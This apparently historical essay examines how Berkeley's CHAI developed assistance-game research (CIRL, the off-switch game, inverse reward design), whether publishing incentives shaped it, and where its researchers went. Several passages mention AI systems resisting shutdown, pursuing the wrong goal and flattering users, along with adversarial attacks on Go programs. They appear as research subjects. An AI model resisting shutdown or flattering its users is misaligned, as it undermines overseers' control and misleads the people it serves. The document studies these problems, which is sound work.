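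In a household test, an assistant had to cook meals for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically for the task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. However, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so the test did not use the main advantage of learning while helping. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues called trials with real users an important next step.

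In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a programming assistant without having it guess what the user wants. They trained it to increase the user's *empowerment*, meaning how much the user's actions can influence what happens next. They describe this as a special case of an assistance game that uses empowerment as a proxy for the user's reward. In practice, they trained the assistant on code that people had written, cutting each example off where another language model could no longer predict the continuation with enough confidence. The assistant learned to write the routine parts and stop when the user had a real decision to make.

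Eighteen programmers compared a coding assistant trained for empowerment with an ordinary one, and 78% preferred it (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. Training for empowerment doesn't require a list of the user's possible goals, so it avoids errors caused by an incomplete list. *AvE* (2020), an earlier study of empowerment, found that guessing the goal works better when the list is short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, empowerment helped people succeed more often, although they took longer.

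Both of these language-model systems came from universities and a Singaporean government research agency. AI companies have done some related research, such as Google's *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, which Laidlaw and colleagues count among the small-scale assistance games. But in 2025 the same researchers still described RLHF and its variants as the dominant way to train AI assistants, and assistance games as a poorly studied alternative. Companies do not disclose everything about how they train their models, so some may have tried assistance games privately.

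In a weaker sense, the companies already use assistance games. Ellis and colleagues point out that learning from human preferences, as in RLHF, is a special case in which the person's only role is to provide information about the reward. This version leaves out the two features that CHAI's researchers cared about most: the person and the machine work on the same task, and the machine is still learning what the person wants while it works.

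## What academic publishing rewarded, and whether it shaped the research

By 2025, companies trained most AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while assistance games were still mostly a subject of academic papers. One possible reason is that reviewers and hiring committees favor small formal models that fit into a conference paper, so CHAI kept building on CIRL and the off-switch game and did less of the work that is harder to publish.

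If academic publishing shaped the research, we would expect reviewers to have praised the theorems and tidy setups, researchers to have cut or reshaped ideas to get them past review, and assistance games to make up much of the center's output. If the research instead followed Russell's earlier commitments, the main ideas should be older than the center, and he should have kept to them when the field's interests moved on. If it followed the funder's wish to make AI safety respectable, CHAI should have cared more about the venue than the subject and sent many kinds of safety research to prestigious conferences.

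### A strategy of respectability

CHAI aimed most of its papers at selective mainstream conferences because, as Russell and the staff put it in 2020, "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". Besides NeurIPS, ICML and HRI, they named the machine-learning conference ICLR and two broader AI conferences, IJCAI and UAI. They believed these papers had helped make safety a respectable field within AI. They repeated the passage almost word for word in April 2022.

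They did not mention careers, but the effect on the research may be much the same. A paper reaches the NeurIPS audience only if NeurIPS reviewers accept it, so even a researcher with no interest in an academic job would have had to satisfy those reviewers.

The 2020 report also contains an example of peer review delaying an idea, the result about cooperating programs that Critch brought with him from MIRI. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, shows how they can cooperate even though each proof seems to depend on the other. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. But the theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, and real programs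 have limited time and memory. Critch proved a version for programs with such limits and published it in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

The reviewers' standard made this result slower to publish and more rigorous. It did not make the subject more practical or fashionable, and CHAI's six target venues did not include a logic journal.

### Four reviews of the founding paper

NIPS has published the four reviews that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues received for the CIRL paper in 2016.

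| Reviewer | Praised | Doubted or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A novel approach, useful where a learner can interact with its teacher | Real data; whether the main example works only because the human and the robot have different actions |
| 2 | A general framework that includes IRL and optimal teaching, and the insight about demonstrations | More rigorous definitions and proofs; found the theorems straightforward |
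| 3 | A novel model that might have practical impact, and a thorough account of earlier work | An earlier example, real-world scenarios, and a reason to use Nash equilibrium |
| 4 | An interesting problem and clear writing | Found novelty and technical quality doubtful, two proofs faulty or unclear, and a central assumption hard to apply in practice |

Reviewer 3 wrote that the theoretical results "did not seem particularly deep" and that the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic or important the new model was. This counts against the claim that reviewers rewarded formal results. None of the four reviewers praised a particular theorem. They liked the new way of posing the problem, and two wanted better proofs.

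Some of the reviewers' questions were about the research itself. Reviewer 1 was right to ask about the human and the robot having different actions. In the paperclip game, the robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the option of 50 of each makes it worthwhile for a human who is nearly indifferent between the items to signal this by making one of each. If the robot had the human's options, two of one item or one of each, then one of each would never be better than two of the preferred item, and the human would gain nothing by teaching. The benefit of teaching doesn't always depend on this difference, since the human and the robot moved in the same way in the grid experiment. Reviewer 2 asked whether teaching did better in that experiment only because the robot saw a single demonstration. This was also a reasonable question, because an ordinary IRL robot might do as well if it saw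 several.

Reviewers 1, 3 and 4 all wanted a closer connection to real situations, but NIPS accepted the paper even though all the humans in it were simulated. For a student deciding what to do next, the acceptance probably mattered more than the requests, because it showed that a new problem, a few straightforward theorems and a simulation were enough.

### A prize for a new problem

The three reviews of *Inverse Reward Design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted a year later, follow a similar pattern. Reviewer 1 found the problem new and the formulation elegant, and recommended acceptance, but thought the main weakness was that the experiments used toy problems, and wanted to see a real task with a reward function that came from a person. Reviewer 3 saw real-world relevance, but found the opening examples confusing and asked whether the method could handle other ways of stating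 goals, such as logical constraints.

Reviewer 2 worried that the central equation was wrong because they had confused two sums in Bayes' rule. The constant $\tilde Z$ is a sum over everything the designer could have *written*. The other sum is over the possible *true* reward functions, and the researchers left it out because it is the same for all of them. After the researchers explained this, the reviewer understood the section much better and changed the score. In this case, review improved the explanation but didn't change the subject of the research.

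Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then presented the work as a talk, one of the most visible slots in the NIPS program, which the conference offered to only a small share of accepted papers. The paper used grid worlds and had no human participants, so the talk is the best single piece of evidence that a leading conference rewarded the kind of research the claim describes. Again, though, the reviewers mostly praised the problem and not the mathematics.

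### Two unifying papers

In 2020 CHAI listed under a single heading two projects that each put many existing methods into one framework. Both had difficulty with reviewers, who should have welcomed such papers if they simply liked tidy formal models.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats demonstrations, corrections and other kinds of feedback as choices a person makes from a set of options. The NeurIPS reviewers at first wondered whether the paper changed what anyone understood or could do, or was closer to a literature review. After the researchers replied, the reviewers decided that it did make existing methods easier to compare, and accepted it.

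The other project was a paper on assistance POMDPs, under review in September 2020, and almost certainly *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Shah and his co-authors. In 2022, Russell and the staff listed that paper at a NeurIPS 2020 workshop on cooperative AI, where it won a best paper award, but they listed no acceptance at a main conference. Workshops are much less selective than main conferences, and hiring committees give them less weight. So CHAI's most direct argument for assistance over the usual way of learning rewards was still a workshop paper more than a year later. The reasons are not public, and the researchers may not have pushed hard for a better venue.

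*AvE*, the study of empowerment, got into the main NeurIPS conference the same year. The reviewers noted that its experiments used simplistic settings, but liked its clear formulation, simulation results and user study.

### A paper rebuilt after rejection

Published reviews can't show what researchers changed after a rejection. Lawrence Chan, first author on the paper about people who are still finding out what they like, described one such case in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026).

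Chan began the project as a CHAI intern in June 2017, on a suggestion from Hadfield-Menell, and drafted the formal model in less than a week. The model, called "cooperative reinforcement learning", was a general version of CIRL in which the human learns about their own reward by experiencing it. Solving it was much harder, because the robot needs a belief about the human's belief about the reward parameter, instead of a belief about the parameter itself as in CIRL. Existing POMDP planners could not solve the problem, so Chan trained a recurrent neural network to act as the robot.

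Chan wrote much of the paper in the last two or three days before the ICML deadline in early 2018, and ICML rejected it. The reviewers pointed out that the framework was general but most of the experiments used *multi-armed bandits*, simple problems in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. They also asked what the lessons were and whether any theorems supported them, and some had misunderstood the method.

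That August, Chan and the co-authors narrowed the paper to bandits, where theorems were easier to prove. They added theorems and renamed the paper *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. They missed the ICLR deadline and sent it to HRI, a smaller conference that both professors on the project liked, and HRI accepted it. Chan is ambivalent about the result because the narrower setting "cut away most of what made the original formalism interesting".

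In a second post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), Chan went through the theorems one by one. The main result is that a robot that ignores the fact that people are still learning what they like can prevent them from ever finding out. Chan thinks this result was worthwhile, and perhaps the use of a neural network to solve the game was too. Most of the rest was there to show competence, so that readers would take those contributions seriously. Chan would now replace the other theorems and much of the space given to experiments with a simple application to data from real people.

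The paper also does not mention CIRL, which inspired it. Chan calls this a serious flaw and probably an overreaction to reviewers. Researchers in this area wrote "robot" partly because many were roboticists, and partly because some academics in the mid-2010s disliked the term "AI".

This is close to what the incentive claim predicts, since a general idea became a small model with theorems that Chan now regards as partly for show. But other readings are possible, because the first version was rushed and the reviewers fairly criticized the gap between its general framework and its narrow experiments. They didn't tell Chan to shrink the framework, and larger experiments would also have closed the gap. This is also only one paper, by a first-time author recalling events from about eight years earlier, and Chan blames ICML's reviewers in one post and ICLR's in the other.

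### What Hadfield-Menell left out

Hadfield-Menell said in an interview that part of the motivation for the CIRL paper was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015" (Filan, 2021). Filan, another of Russell's students, interviewed him for a podcast about research into existential risk from AI.

Hadfield-Menell was talking about the limits on how much people can tell a machine about what they want. To specify a machine's behavior completely, someone would have to say what it should do in response to everything it might observe. Nobody can think of all those situations, let alone judge them. He therefore distinguishes information about how the world will unfold if the machine takes a particular action from normative information, which is about how good each outcome would be. A machine may collect the first kind quickly, but normative information has to come from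 people, who can provide only so much. He thinks a machine should limit some of what it does, such as how fast it changes the world, according to how much normative information it has.

This argument is about advanced machines in general, and a reviewer would have found it hard to check. Hadfield-Menell did not say that a reviewer made him remove it, so he probably never submitted it. His remark is in some tension with one of CHAI's stated goals. Russell and the staff wrote in 2020 that researchers should say in print that they want to reduce risk, because this would make it easier for others to publish on the subject. The CIRL paper left out the more ambitious part of the argument, but it did mention the danger. It drew a comparison with King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for, and Reviewer 3 asked for more on this.

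In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell gave reasons for using small formal models that were unrelated to reviewers. Earlier in his PhD he had worked on how robots plan their movements, and he had to make sure that the tests and simulations captured what he wanted from the robot. He could do this by trial and error because a failed experiment in a lab does little harm. Fewer mistakes are acceptable in real-world systems, so he wanted to study how people turn a vague aim into a goal for a machine.

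He described assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool, which researchers could use to compare ways of communicating goals, find which ones fail when people make mistakes, and identify what to work on next, such as better estimates of uncertainty. Researchers who want such a tool have good reason to keep it simple. He did not think that building current systems as solutions to assistance games would reduce existential risk much, because existing methods could not track uncertainty well enough for a machine powerful enough to be dangerous.

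Chan is more critical of the formal approach, and thinks that models of this type were too hard to apply to large AI systems and not very fruitful as theory. This criticism doesn't establish why researchers built the models, because a researcher can sincerely pursue a mistaken idea or pursue a good one for the sake of a job.

### How many papers were about assistance games

The list of publications in the 2020 report allows a rough test of whether the center built mainly on CIRL and the off-switch game. Russell and the staff grouped their most important papers under headings, and their overview connects five of them with assistance games: CIRL, the off switch and obedience, inverse reward design, games with more realistic humans, and the unification of preference learning. Those five headings include 13 of the 183 publications, or 7%.

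| Where the 13 papers appeared | Papers |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) | 4 |
| ICML | 2 |
| IJCAI | 2 |
| HRI | 2 |
| International Symposium on Robotics Research | 1 |
| Workshop | 1 |
| Under review in 2020, later at NeurIPS | 1 |

The rule is generous in some ways, since it includes *LESS is More* and the Overcooked study, neither of which is strictly about an assistance game. Removing both, along with two other studies of human behavior and the paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, would reduce the count from 13 to eight. Adding two papers about wrong models of people and the one on learning preferences from the state of a room would instead raise it to 16. The share is between 4% and 9% under any of these rules. Excluding the 44 publications from the Cornell and Michigan branches raises the main figure only to 9%.

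The later reports do not group papers in this way, so they allow only a cruder count by title. In 2020, four titles contained "assistance", "assistive", "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" or "off-switch". In 2022, Russell and the staff counted 54 publications for the period they covered, and three of the titles they listed contained one of these terms: *AvE* at NeurIPS, the workshop paper by Shah and his co-authors, and a paper on safe and assistive AI at AAAI, another large AI conference. In the report for the year to May 2023, they counted 32 papers by student researchers, and only one title on their full list contained any of the terms. That paper is about helping people learn motor skills, so it probably doesn't involve an assistance game.

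Titles are a poor guide, since a rule based on them finds only four of the 13 papers from 2020. In 2023 the staff still put assistance games first among the center's research areas, but they described the area loosely as the study of how AI systems can learn from imperfect human instructions. At least four of the listed papers, all about learning rewards from people, would fit that description.

These counts don't support the idea that assistance games took over the center's research. They are weaker evidence against the broader suspicion that academics did whatever they could publish, because most of the other 170 entries are also conference or journal papers, on subjects from auctions to self-driving cars. The counts are also a poor measure of importance, since Russell and the staff featured the assistance-game papers most prominently in their account of the center's results.

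### Work that did not fit, and messy work that did

Some of the center's most visible products were books and reports rather than conference papers. Russell wanted his 352-page book, *Human Compatible*, to reach the public and to move safety to the center of AI. He and Peter Norvig also put the new model, with most of the technical material from CHAI's papers, into the 2020 edition of their textbook, which almost 1,500 universities used. *ARCHES*, a long report by Critch and David Krueger, examines how 29 areas of research bear on existential risk. It introduces *prepotence*, a property weaker than superintelligence that could arrive earlier and still threaten humanity.

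The people behind these works had unusual freedom. Russell was a famous professor, and Critch was a research scientist who had already worked outside universities. This fits a weaker version of the incentive claim, that publishing pressure falls mainly on students. But Shah was a student when he started his newsletter, which would barely count toward a faculty job. By 2020 it had a team of 12 and summaries of almost 1,500 papers.

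Conferences also accepted work on messier subjects. At ICLR in 2020, Adam Gleave and his co-authors, including Russell, presented attacks that exposed serious failures in game-playing programs that had seemed reliable in other tests. In 2023, an overlapping team had a paper at ICML on beating superhuman Go programs. According to Russell and the staff, the winning strategy was so silly that no human player would fall for it. Both papers reported experiments on large trained systems and offered no neat theory of human preferences. ICML had also accepted a 2022 paper by Micah Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan on the social media problem that the basic assistance game leaves out. It covered how to estimate and discourage changes that recommender systems cause in people's preferences.

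How hard a topic is to publish also depends on the field. The structure of human values, one of the topics Open Philanthropy suggested, is a messy subject for a machine-learning conference but an ordinary one for a psychologist. Psychology journals and conferences published a good part of Griffiths's work.

### MIRI and the companies

MIRI is a useful comparison because its researchers worked at a nonprofit and did not need papers to get tenure. Their treatment of the shutdown problem is also a small formal model, with a button, a coin and a few invented payoffs. Carey, whom MIRI supported, answered the off-switch game with more small games. People without much academic pressure evidently found toy models useful for thinking about machines that did not exist yet.

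The two groups differed more in the kind of result they produced. At a workshop, Soares and colleagues mainly described how several proposals for a shutdown button fail. CHAI's "The Off-Switch Game," published at IJCAI, proved that a machine will defer to a human under stated assumptions. Reviewers may well prefer a positive theorem to a list of failures, but a handful of examples can't establish that. Later work is even harder to compare because MIRI decided in late 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default.

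Company research undermines another part of the claim. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs with an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compared short clips of behavior. They presented the work at NIPS 2017, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also gave their talk on inverse reward design. So reviewers were willing to accept larger experiments with neural networks and human feedback. If CHAI did less of this work than the companies, that was probably more because it lacked engineers and computing power than because conferences wouldn't take the results.

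The company method had won by 2022. Chan describes it as much cruder than CIRL, but it was easier to use with large models. This was hard to foresee in 2017, when the most impressive AI systems were programs such as AlphaGo, which could not predict what people want. The language model GPT-2 came out only after Chan had posted the finished bandit paper. Researchers who chose small games at the time did not have today's chatbots to study instead.

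### Weighing the three explanations

The dates suggest that the research grew out of Russell's earlier commitments. Both his outline of the assistance game and the CIRL preprint are older than the center, so the center's own incentives cannot have produced the idea. Academic incentives in general could have, since everyone involved already worked at a university, but a professor of Russell's standing had little to gain from one more conference paper. He was still working on the idea in 2026, ten years after CIRL, when he and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented efficient algorithms for assistance games at ICML.

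Russell's commitments explain the later papers less well, because he co-authored only five of the 13. Hadfield-Menell is the only researcher who is an author of all eight papers that remain under the stricter rule. The early research on assistance games was largely the program of one PhD student, who had to turn his work into a connected dissertation. A series of papers that each relax one assumption of the same model suits that purpose well. The need to produce a dissertation is also an academic incentive, but it is not the one in the original claim.

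The funder's wish for respectability fits CHAI's stated strategy and the wide range of subjects on its lists, but it does not explain why the CIRL paper went to NIPS. NIPS selects papers months before it meets in December, so Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had almost certainly submitted the paper before the founding grant became public in August 2016. Ambitious machine-learning researchers sent their best work to NIPS anyway.

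The evidence that publishing changed the research is strongest for individual papers. By their own accounts, Chan narrowed a model and added theorems after a rejection, and Hadfield-Menell kept an argument out of a paper because he expected reviewers to object. The claim that publishing also decided which problems the center worked on is only an inference. No one at CHAI has said they chose assistance games because such papers were easy to publish, and judging by the reviews, papers on a different kind of new problem might have done as well.

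The record can't show work that nobody started. In 2020, Russell and the staff wrote that most AI researchers would probably not give up the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one works in practice. They suggested trying it in recommender systems, digital assistants and personal robots. The first study of an assistance game with a huge number of possible goals, the house-building study by Laidlaw and colleagues, did not appear until 2025. A habit of writing small, publishable papers could explain the delay, but so could the difficulty of the problem.

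## Training, hiring and where the researchers went

CHAI's ideas also spread through the people it trained. In the 2020 progress report, Russell and the staff listed four kinds of formal training: advice from professors and older students, two weekly seminars, graduate courses, and selecting and mentoring interns. The PhD students valued informal training even more, including mentoring one another, arguing about ideas, and mixing with Berkeley's other AI researchers.

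### Courses, interns and applicants

By 2020, Russell had taught three graduate courses on the subject with colleagues. The first, "Human-Compatible AI", was in spring 2016, before the center existed. In fall 2018 he and Critch taught "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence", about machines with abilities as broad as a person's. In spring 2020 he taught "Foundations for Beneficial AI" with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. That course was mainly about how to make decisions on behalf of many people, which the original one-person model leaves out.

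These courses brought in some of the main contributors. Jaime Fisac took the 2016 course and later led the work in which humans teach robots and the robots interpret human actions as teaching. Russell and the staff also credited the courses with getting Smitha Milli, first author on the robot obedience study, interested in the research.

The center held two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary. At the technical seminar, students also heard from people with approaches to safety other than assistance games, such as Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Catherine Olsson, then at OpenAI.

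Internships began in 2017 and let people try research before committing to a PhD. Chan, who started the bandit paper as an intern that summer, later became a PhD student of Dragan and Russell. According to CHAI, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Michelle Li also returned as PhD students. Andrew Garber, who finished his bachelor's degree in 2024, came as an intern to study assistance games in which the machine has information that the human lacks. He was first author on the paper about the partially observable off-switch game.

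There is some evidence that the center attracted students to Berkeley. In 2020, Russell and the staff wrote that more and more applicants for PhD places in Berkeley's AI lab were mentioning CHAI. They gave no numbers, and several of the center's professors sat on the committee that chose the students. Interest in AI safety was also growing generally, so these applicants may have wanted to work on safety without having assistance games in mind.

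### The workshop and the newsletter

CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. The organizers chose guests largely on earlier participants' recommendations. A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to change their work significantly. This is a large share, but people who come on a colleague's recommendation are probably easier to influence than most, and the staff did not report what the changes were.

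The workshop was back in person by its sixth year, at the Asilomar conference grounds on the California coast. For the tenth workshop, in June 2026, CHAI invited about 250 people and guaranteed a place to anyone whose poster it accepted. One of its 15 suggested poster topics covered assistance games and human-AI collaboration. The others included guardrails for language models, AI governance and the formal verification of AI systems.

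Shah's Alignment Newsletter reached far more people than the workshop. It came out weekly in English and Mandarin and summarized safety research from around the world. This made CHAI useful to the whole field, but the newsletter presented the center's own model as one approach among many.

### What a job talk rewards

In 2020 Russell and the staff said that, as far as they knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk focused on the risks of misaligned AI and on the center's new model. He spent a year as a research scientist at Facebook and then, as they reported in 2022, started at MIT in July 2021.

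Most of the audience at a job talk works on something else, so a candidate benefits from having a problem that outsiders can understand quickly, a few clearly related results, and a plan for the next several years. Hadfield-Menell's research suited this format well. He could introduce the problem with King Midas, state it as a two-player game, and present the off switch and inverse reward design as consequences. A large piece of shared software or a survey of 29 research areas would be harder to build such a talk around. Hiring therefore gives students a reason to work on small, connected models, whether or not they care what reviewers think.

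The dates make it less likely that students chose assistance games mainly to become professors. If Hadfield-Menell was the first to succeed with a job talk focused on misalignment and the new model, as CHAI claims, students who joined in 2016 or 2017 had no example to follow. Robotics must have looked safer, because Stanford had already hired Dorsa Sadigh and Princeton had hired Fisac. If CHAI is right, neither of them gave a talk with that focus.

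Publication and citation counts don't explain why MIT chose Hadfield-Menell. In September 2020 he had 33 publications, 519 citations and an h-index of 10, while Fisac had 36 publications, 697 citations and an h-index of 14. The committee must have given weight to other things, such as Hadfield-Menell's recommendation letters or the originality of the problem he worked on.

Most of the center's students did not become professors. *Our People* lists 15 former PhD students with these employers, although some entries are out of date:

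| Employer | Former PhD students |
|---|---|
| Technology companies | Michael Dennis and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
| AI safety organizations | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
| Universities | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fisac (Princeton), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) |

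The list leaves out at least one professor, Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon. Even with her, only four of 16 would have faculty jobs. Students may still have chosen their topics with a faculty job in mind, but they had other good options. Candidates at a safety organization or an AI company don't need to give a job talk that appeals to a whole department.

### What they kept and what they dropped

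Fernández Fisac has stayed closer to the original model than the center's other former students who became professors. In their July 2026 paper, he and Lazarski kept the shared reward, the hidden goal and the human who teaches. They changed the order of play so that the robot sees the human's move before it responds, and replaced the full solution with their single round of reasoning. The robot also plans as if it will know the goal after the next step. Bajcsy's robot arm used a similar shortcut as an approximation in 2017, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that their shortcut gives the exact answer in the games they studied. They also treated equivalent block placements as a single action to avoid the flaw in the Boltzmann model that *LESS is More* had tried to correct.

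Hadfield-Menell has moved further from assistance games. His MIT lab, the Algorithmic Alignment Group, lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025, and only one mentions assistance games in its title, *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025). Four researchers wrote it, including Andreea Bobu, who co-wrote *LESS is More*, and the same four had written a 2024 paper on inferring people's goals from open-ended dialogue. Much of the lab's other work tests, attacks or audits AI systems, or deals with law and policy. One of Hadfield-Menell's students, Stephen Casper, is an author on six of the eight papers from 2025. Casper's interests seem to have shaped the lab's output, much as Hadfield-Menell's shaped CHAI's early work when he was a student there.

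He still works on some of the questions behind the assistance game. The lab has published on recommender systems whose users' preferences change, and on users who behave strategically toward a recommender. In both cases, as in the original game, people's behavior does not directly show what they want.

Sadigh came to CHAI from another Berkeley lab through a collaboration with Dragan. Russell and the staff judged in 2020 that 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 were directly related to the center's goals. She still aimed to infer what people want, but often used a different model of the person. In one 2020 study, her group used a theory from behavioral economics about how people misjudge risks and found that it predicted people's mistakes better. In another that year, the group combined demonstrations with questions about which of two options someone prefers. She also studied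 roads shared by many drivers and self-driving cars, where people's conflicting interests are part of the problem.

Researchers also joined CHAI from other groups. Erdem Bıyık, who did his PhD with Sadigh, came as a postdoc in 2022 and then became a professor at the University of Southern California.

Bajcsy continued to study how a robot arm can learn from physical corrections. One weakness of the method is that the robot's list of possible objectives may not cover what the person wants, and in 2020 she wrote a paper with Bobu, Fisac and Dragan on measuring how far the list falls short. Her 2017 experiment had avoided this problem by giving the robot the relevant features in advance. By May 2023, according to Russell and the staff, she was a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

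Shah may have given up more of the model. According to his CHAI profile, he works on Google DeepMind's technical safety team and wants to specify good behavior in ways other than reward functions, preferably ways that take people little effort. An assistance game, by contrast, represents everything the person wants as a reward function. But the profile gives a subscriber count for his newsletter that was already out of date in 2020, so parts of it probably predate his move to DeepMind, and it is a poor guide to his current work.

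Gleave founded FAR.AI, a safety research organization, and finished his PhD in 2023. He continued to work on reward learning, and that year he published a paper with Russell and others on which reward functions a learner can't tell apart, a question that goes back to Ng and Russell's work in 2000. He also kept looking for hidden weaknesses in strong systems, such as the Go programs that his team beat.

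FAR.AI's page *Stuart Russell* lists the Go attack and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell co-wrote. The paper also aims for provable safety. It proposes that developers use a model of the world, a written safety specification and a program that checks mathematically whether the AI system meets the specification. The guarantee would come from this check, whereas in an assistance game it comes from the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

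Many of these researchers worked together again on a 2023 paper about the open problems and fundamental limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that companies had adopted. CHAI's *Research* lists the paper, and at least 12 of its 32 authors have been professors, students, postdocs, interns or affiliates at CHAI, including Dragan, Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell.

### Two professors with company jobs

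Dragan and Abbeel, two of the four inventors of the assistance game, also have jobs in industry. FAR.AI's page *Anca Dragan* lists her as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at Berkeley. An automated check dated May 1, 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, found that she was on leave from Berkeley.

She has continued to work on assistance games since taking the company job. In 2025 she co-authored both the house-building study and the paper on training assistants to empower people. She co-invented the model and directs safety research at a company that trains some of the largest AI systems, but this is not evidence that the company trains them with assistance games.

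Abbeel has combined academic and industry work since CHAI began. He was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017, when both founding papers came out. In August 2024 Amazon hired him and two other founders of his robotics company, Covariant. CHAI still lists Abbeel and Dragan among its faculty, and its profiles describe them only as Berkeley professors.

### The center in late 2026

Russell still directs CHAI, and since 2022 he has also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Mark Nitzberg is the executive director and Sarah Otis the assistant director. Critch is now a part-time research scientist and spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI.

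The center lists ten faculty members. Seven were among the eight professors named in the founding grant, and the other three are Lombrozo, Pierson and Chang. The eighth professor named in the grant, Joseph Halpern of Cornell, is not listed. CHAI's *Our Research* describes the center as both a research lab and the hub of a network that extends to law, philosophy, economics and public health.

Only three of the 21 graduate students listed by the center mention assistance games in their profiles: Arnaud Fickinger, Cassidy Laidlaw and Mark Bedaywi. At least six others study related subjects, such as cooperation between people and AI or learning people's preferences. Seven of the 21, including Fickinger and Laidlaw, began in 2019 or 2020 and would normally have finished by now. If those two have left, Bedaywi is the only one of the three still there.

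Assistance games don't appear in any of the center's latest news items. The closest item is about a project by CHAI researchers on how a machine should decide when to act by itself and when to ask an expert. A related study found that asking for help when uncertain mostly prevents a machine from pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, but the methods still have substantial weaknesses. Other items cover political neutrality, chatbots that flatter their users, and how to combine feedback from people who disagree. The idea that a machine should recognize its own uncertainty remains common at the center, though researchers often use it without the two-player game.

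Russell still works on assistance games, along with other topics. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Stuart Russell 0001*, lists 2025 papers on the partially observable off-switch game and on monitoring language models' internal representations of the world. The center's work was also mixed in 2020, when assistance games were a minority of it.

### Whether the approach still depends on Berkeley

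Research on assistance games would now continue without Berkeley, but much of the most ambitious recent work still comes from there. Berkeley researchers produced the house-building assistant in 2025, and Ananthakrishnan and four colleagues, all at Berkeley, wrote the 2026 paper on efficient algorithms. The five include Bedaywi and both of his advisers, Russell and Nika Haghtalab, who is a CHAI affiliate.

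Professors who trained at CHAI now lead the groups at Princeton and MIT that publish on assistance games. Many of the other people associated with the subject also have ties to the center. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, part of a survey of AI safety research, names Dragan, Russell, David Krueger, Joar Skalse and Caspar Oesterheld. Krueger is a CHAI affiliate, and Skalse and Oesterheld have both written papers with Russell.

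Some work also comes from people with no obvious connection to CHAI, including REVOIR, the system that decides when a language model should ask a question. In research on user interfaces, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, treat the user and the assistant as two agents who make a series of decisions under uncertainty. They cover recommendation engines and adaptive software as well as intelligent assistants, and argue that research on such interfaces lacks a shared conceptual foundation. Ten years after the CIRL paper, then, researchers in a neighboring field still saw a need to argue for this general kind of model.
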